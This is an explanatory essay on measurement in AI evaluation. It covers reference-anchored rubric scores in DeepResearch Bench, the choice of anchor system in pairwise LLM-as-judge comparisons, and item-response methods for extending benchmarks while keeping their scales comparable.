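DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks, uses one reference response for each task. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, explain that judges who scored reports one at a time tended to give them all high marks. They therefore have a language model write weighted criteria for each task, under four fixed dimensions such as comprehensiveness and readability. The judge sees the system's report and the reference report together and scores both on every criterion. If the weighted totals are T for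 the system and R for the reference, the item score is

T / (T + R)

A report that earns as many points as the reference gets 0.5, which the benchmark reports as 50. The reference reports came from Google's Gemini Deep Research in April 2025, so we would expect the same product to score near 50, and it scored 48.9 when tested later. OpenAI's agent scored 47.0 and Perplexity's 42.3.

These scores are easy to misread. Du and colleagues compare scores of 45 and 50 to human marks of 90 and 100, and advise readers to look at rankings and proportional differences instead of absolute values. If an item score p is written as a fraction, the ratio of the report's points to its reference's is p/(1 − p). One report in *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) scored 55.34 out of 100, so it earned about 24% more points than its reference.

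The formula gives the same score when both totals change by the same proportion, such as when a strict judge cuts each by a fifth. When the totals are positive, the score always lies between 0 and 1, so it can't reach the extreme values that the formula with two reference levels can produce.

But a constant added to both totals doesn't cancel. Suppose a report earns 0.6 and the reference earns 0.4, for a score of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.60. If easy criteria that both reports meet are then added and make up half of the total weight, the totals become 0.8 and 0.7, and the score falls to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7) = 0.53. Adding easy criteria therefore still shrinks the differences between systems on that item. In Stevens's terms, one reference level is enough only if zero points has a fixed meaning, which it doesn't with rubrics, whereas two reference levels fix both the zero and the unit.

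The score also becomes less sensitive as systems overtake the reference. Going from 1.0 to 1.1 times the reference's points adds 2.4 to the score out of 100, while going from 2.0 to 2.1 times adds only 1.1. This matters because the benchmark is still in use. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (September 2026) gives results from the same formula.

The reference is also not completely fixed, because the judge reads both reports together and may give the reference lower marks when the other report is brilliant. Du and colleagues report that their scores follow human ratings closely, but the correlation between average scores was calculated from only four agents.

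### Which anchor to choose

The choice of reference can change the ranking of systems as well as the scale of the scores. The best evidence comes from pairwise judging in which all systems are compared with the same opponent, called the anchor. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tried each of 22 systems as the anchor on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0 and compared the resulting rankings with one based on people's votes.

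Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.18 to 0.31 higher with the best anchor than with the worst, depending on the judge. The choice of judge mattered about as much. When every system was compared with every other, without an anchor, tau was 0.18 higher with the best of the five judges than with the worst.

The strongest and weakest systems made the worst anchors. OpenAI's o3, the top system in the set, beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts can't help rank the others. With o3 as the anchor, two other systems received different verdicts only 45% of the time, compared with 61% when the anchor was the mid-ranked o3 Mini. To detect a small advantage (one system doing better on 55% of the prompts that separate the two), an evaluator using o3 as the anchor would need about 1,370 prompts, nearly twice as many as the benchmark has.

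Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend choosing an anchor from the middle of the field and replacing it as the field improves. This makes rankings sharper, but a fixed scale needs an anchor that never changes. An evaluator can replace the anchor and still keep the scale by scoring the old and new anchors side by side for a while and converting between them. Exam boards do this when they link each new form of a test to an earlier one, though each link adds some error.

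The problem should be milder for rubric scores. They show how far a system falls below a strong reference, so they can still distinguish two systems that both lose to it. The reference affects the ranking only by changing how much each item counts.

### Freezing the scale and adding items

Evaluators don't need to convert scores if they save the rubrics and the judge's exact version and instructions, and reuse them for every new system.

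The rubrics and the judge both need to stay fixed, because a judge's severity depends on the rubric. In Sunkavalli's study, the judges' severity on the same essays shifted when they were asked for one overall mark instead of five separate ones, by amounts ranging from 0.79 standard deviations in one direction to 0.41 in the other. A correction calculated for one set of rubrics may therefore be wrong for another.

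An evaluator can't fully control whether a commercial judge stays frozen. During that study, the hosting platform cut off access to Claude Sonnet 4 after it had marked the Brazilian essays but before it could mark the English ones. A model with published weights is safer because the evaluator can keep a copy. Saving every response also helps, because a new judge can rescore them all if the old one becomes unavailable.

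A frozen benchmark eventually becomes too easy or out of date, so its owner will want to add items. Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Pains*, adapt a method from educational testing called fixed-parameter calibration. It uses an item response model in which a system can have several abilities:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a·θ + d)))

θ is the list of a system's abilities, a is how strongly a question depends on each of them, and d is how easy the question is. The researchers fit the model to the first dataset and choose about 100 representative questions as anchors. When a new dataset arrives, they estimate a and d for its questions but keep the anchors' values unchanged. The new questions therefore have to fit the old scale. The more common approach re-estimates everything each time, which shifts earlier systems' abilities and makes old results hard to compare with new ones.

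A new system then answers only the anchors, and the model predicts its score on the full set. In tests with more than 400 language models, the predictions were typically within two or three points of the real scores. On six well-known datasets, the predicted and real rankings had a correlation of 0.94 with 100 anchors per dataset. Averaging the scores on 100 random questions gave 0.91, so most of the accuracy came from having 100 questions. With 25 questions per dataset, the gap was wider, at 0.88 against 0.82. Choosing the anchors that separated models most sharply gave clearly worse predictions than choosing a varied set.

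*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses a Rasch model to assign fixed difficulties to a set of anchor questions. When a system is too strong or too weak for the existing questions, the method generates new ones and places them on the same scale. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) describes a looser link, which fits each period's data separately and then finds the conversion that best aligns the anchors, giving more weight to anchors with more responses.

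In principle, the same method could extend a rubric benchmark by treating each criterion as a question. The old criteria would keep their estimated difficulties, and results from systems graded on both old and new criteria would place the new ones on the same scale. This is still common-person linking, so it works only if the same few abilities explain the verdicts on old and new items.

It also needs far more systems than rubric benchmarks usually have. On the six datasets, Habba and colleagues got unstable results with 25 reference models and reliable ones only with about 100, while LifeSearch compares twelve systems. All the questions in Habba and colleagues' tests also had answers that a program can mark right or wrong, so the error of two or three points doesn't include disagreement between judges or changes in the rubrics.
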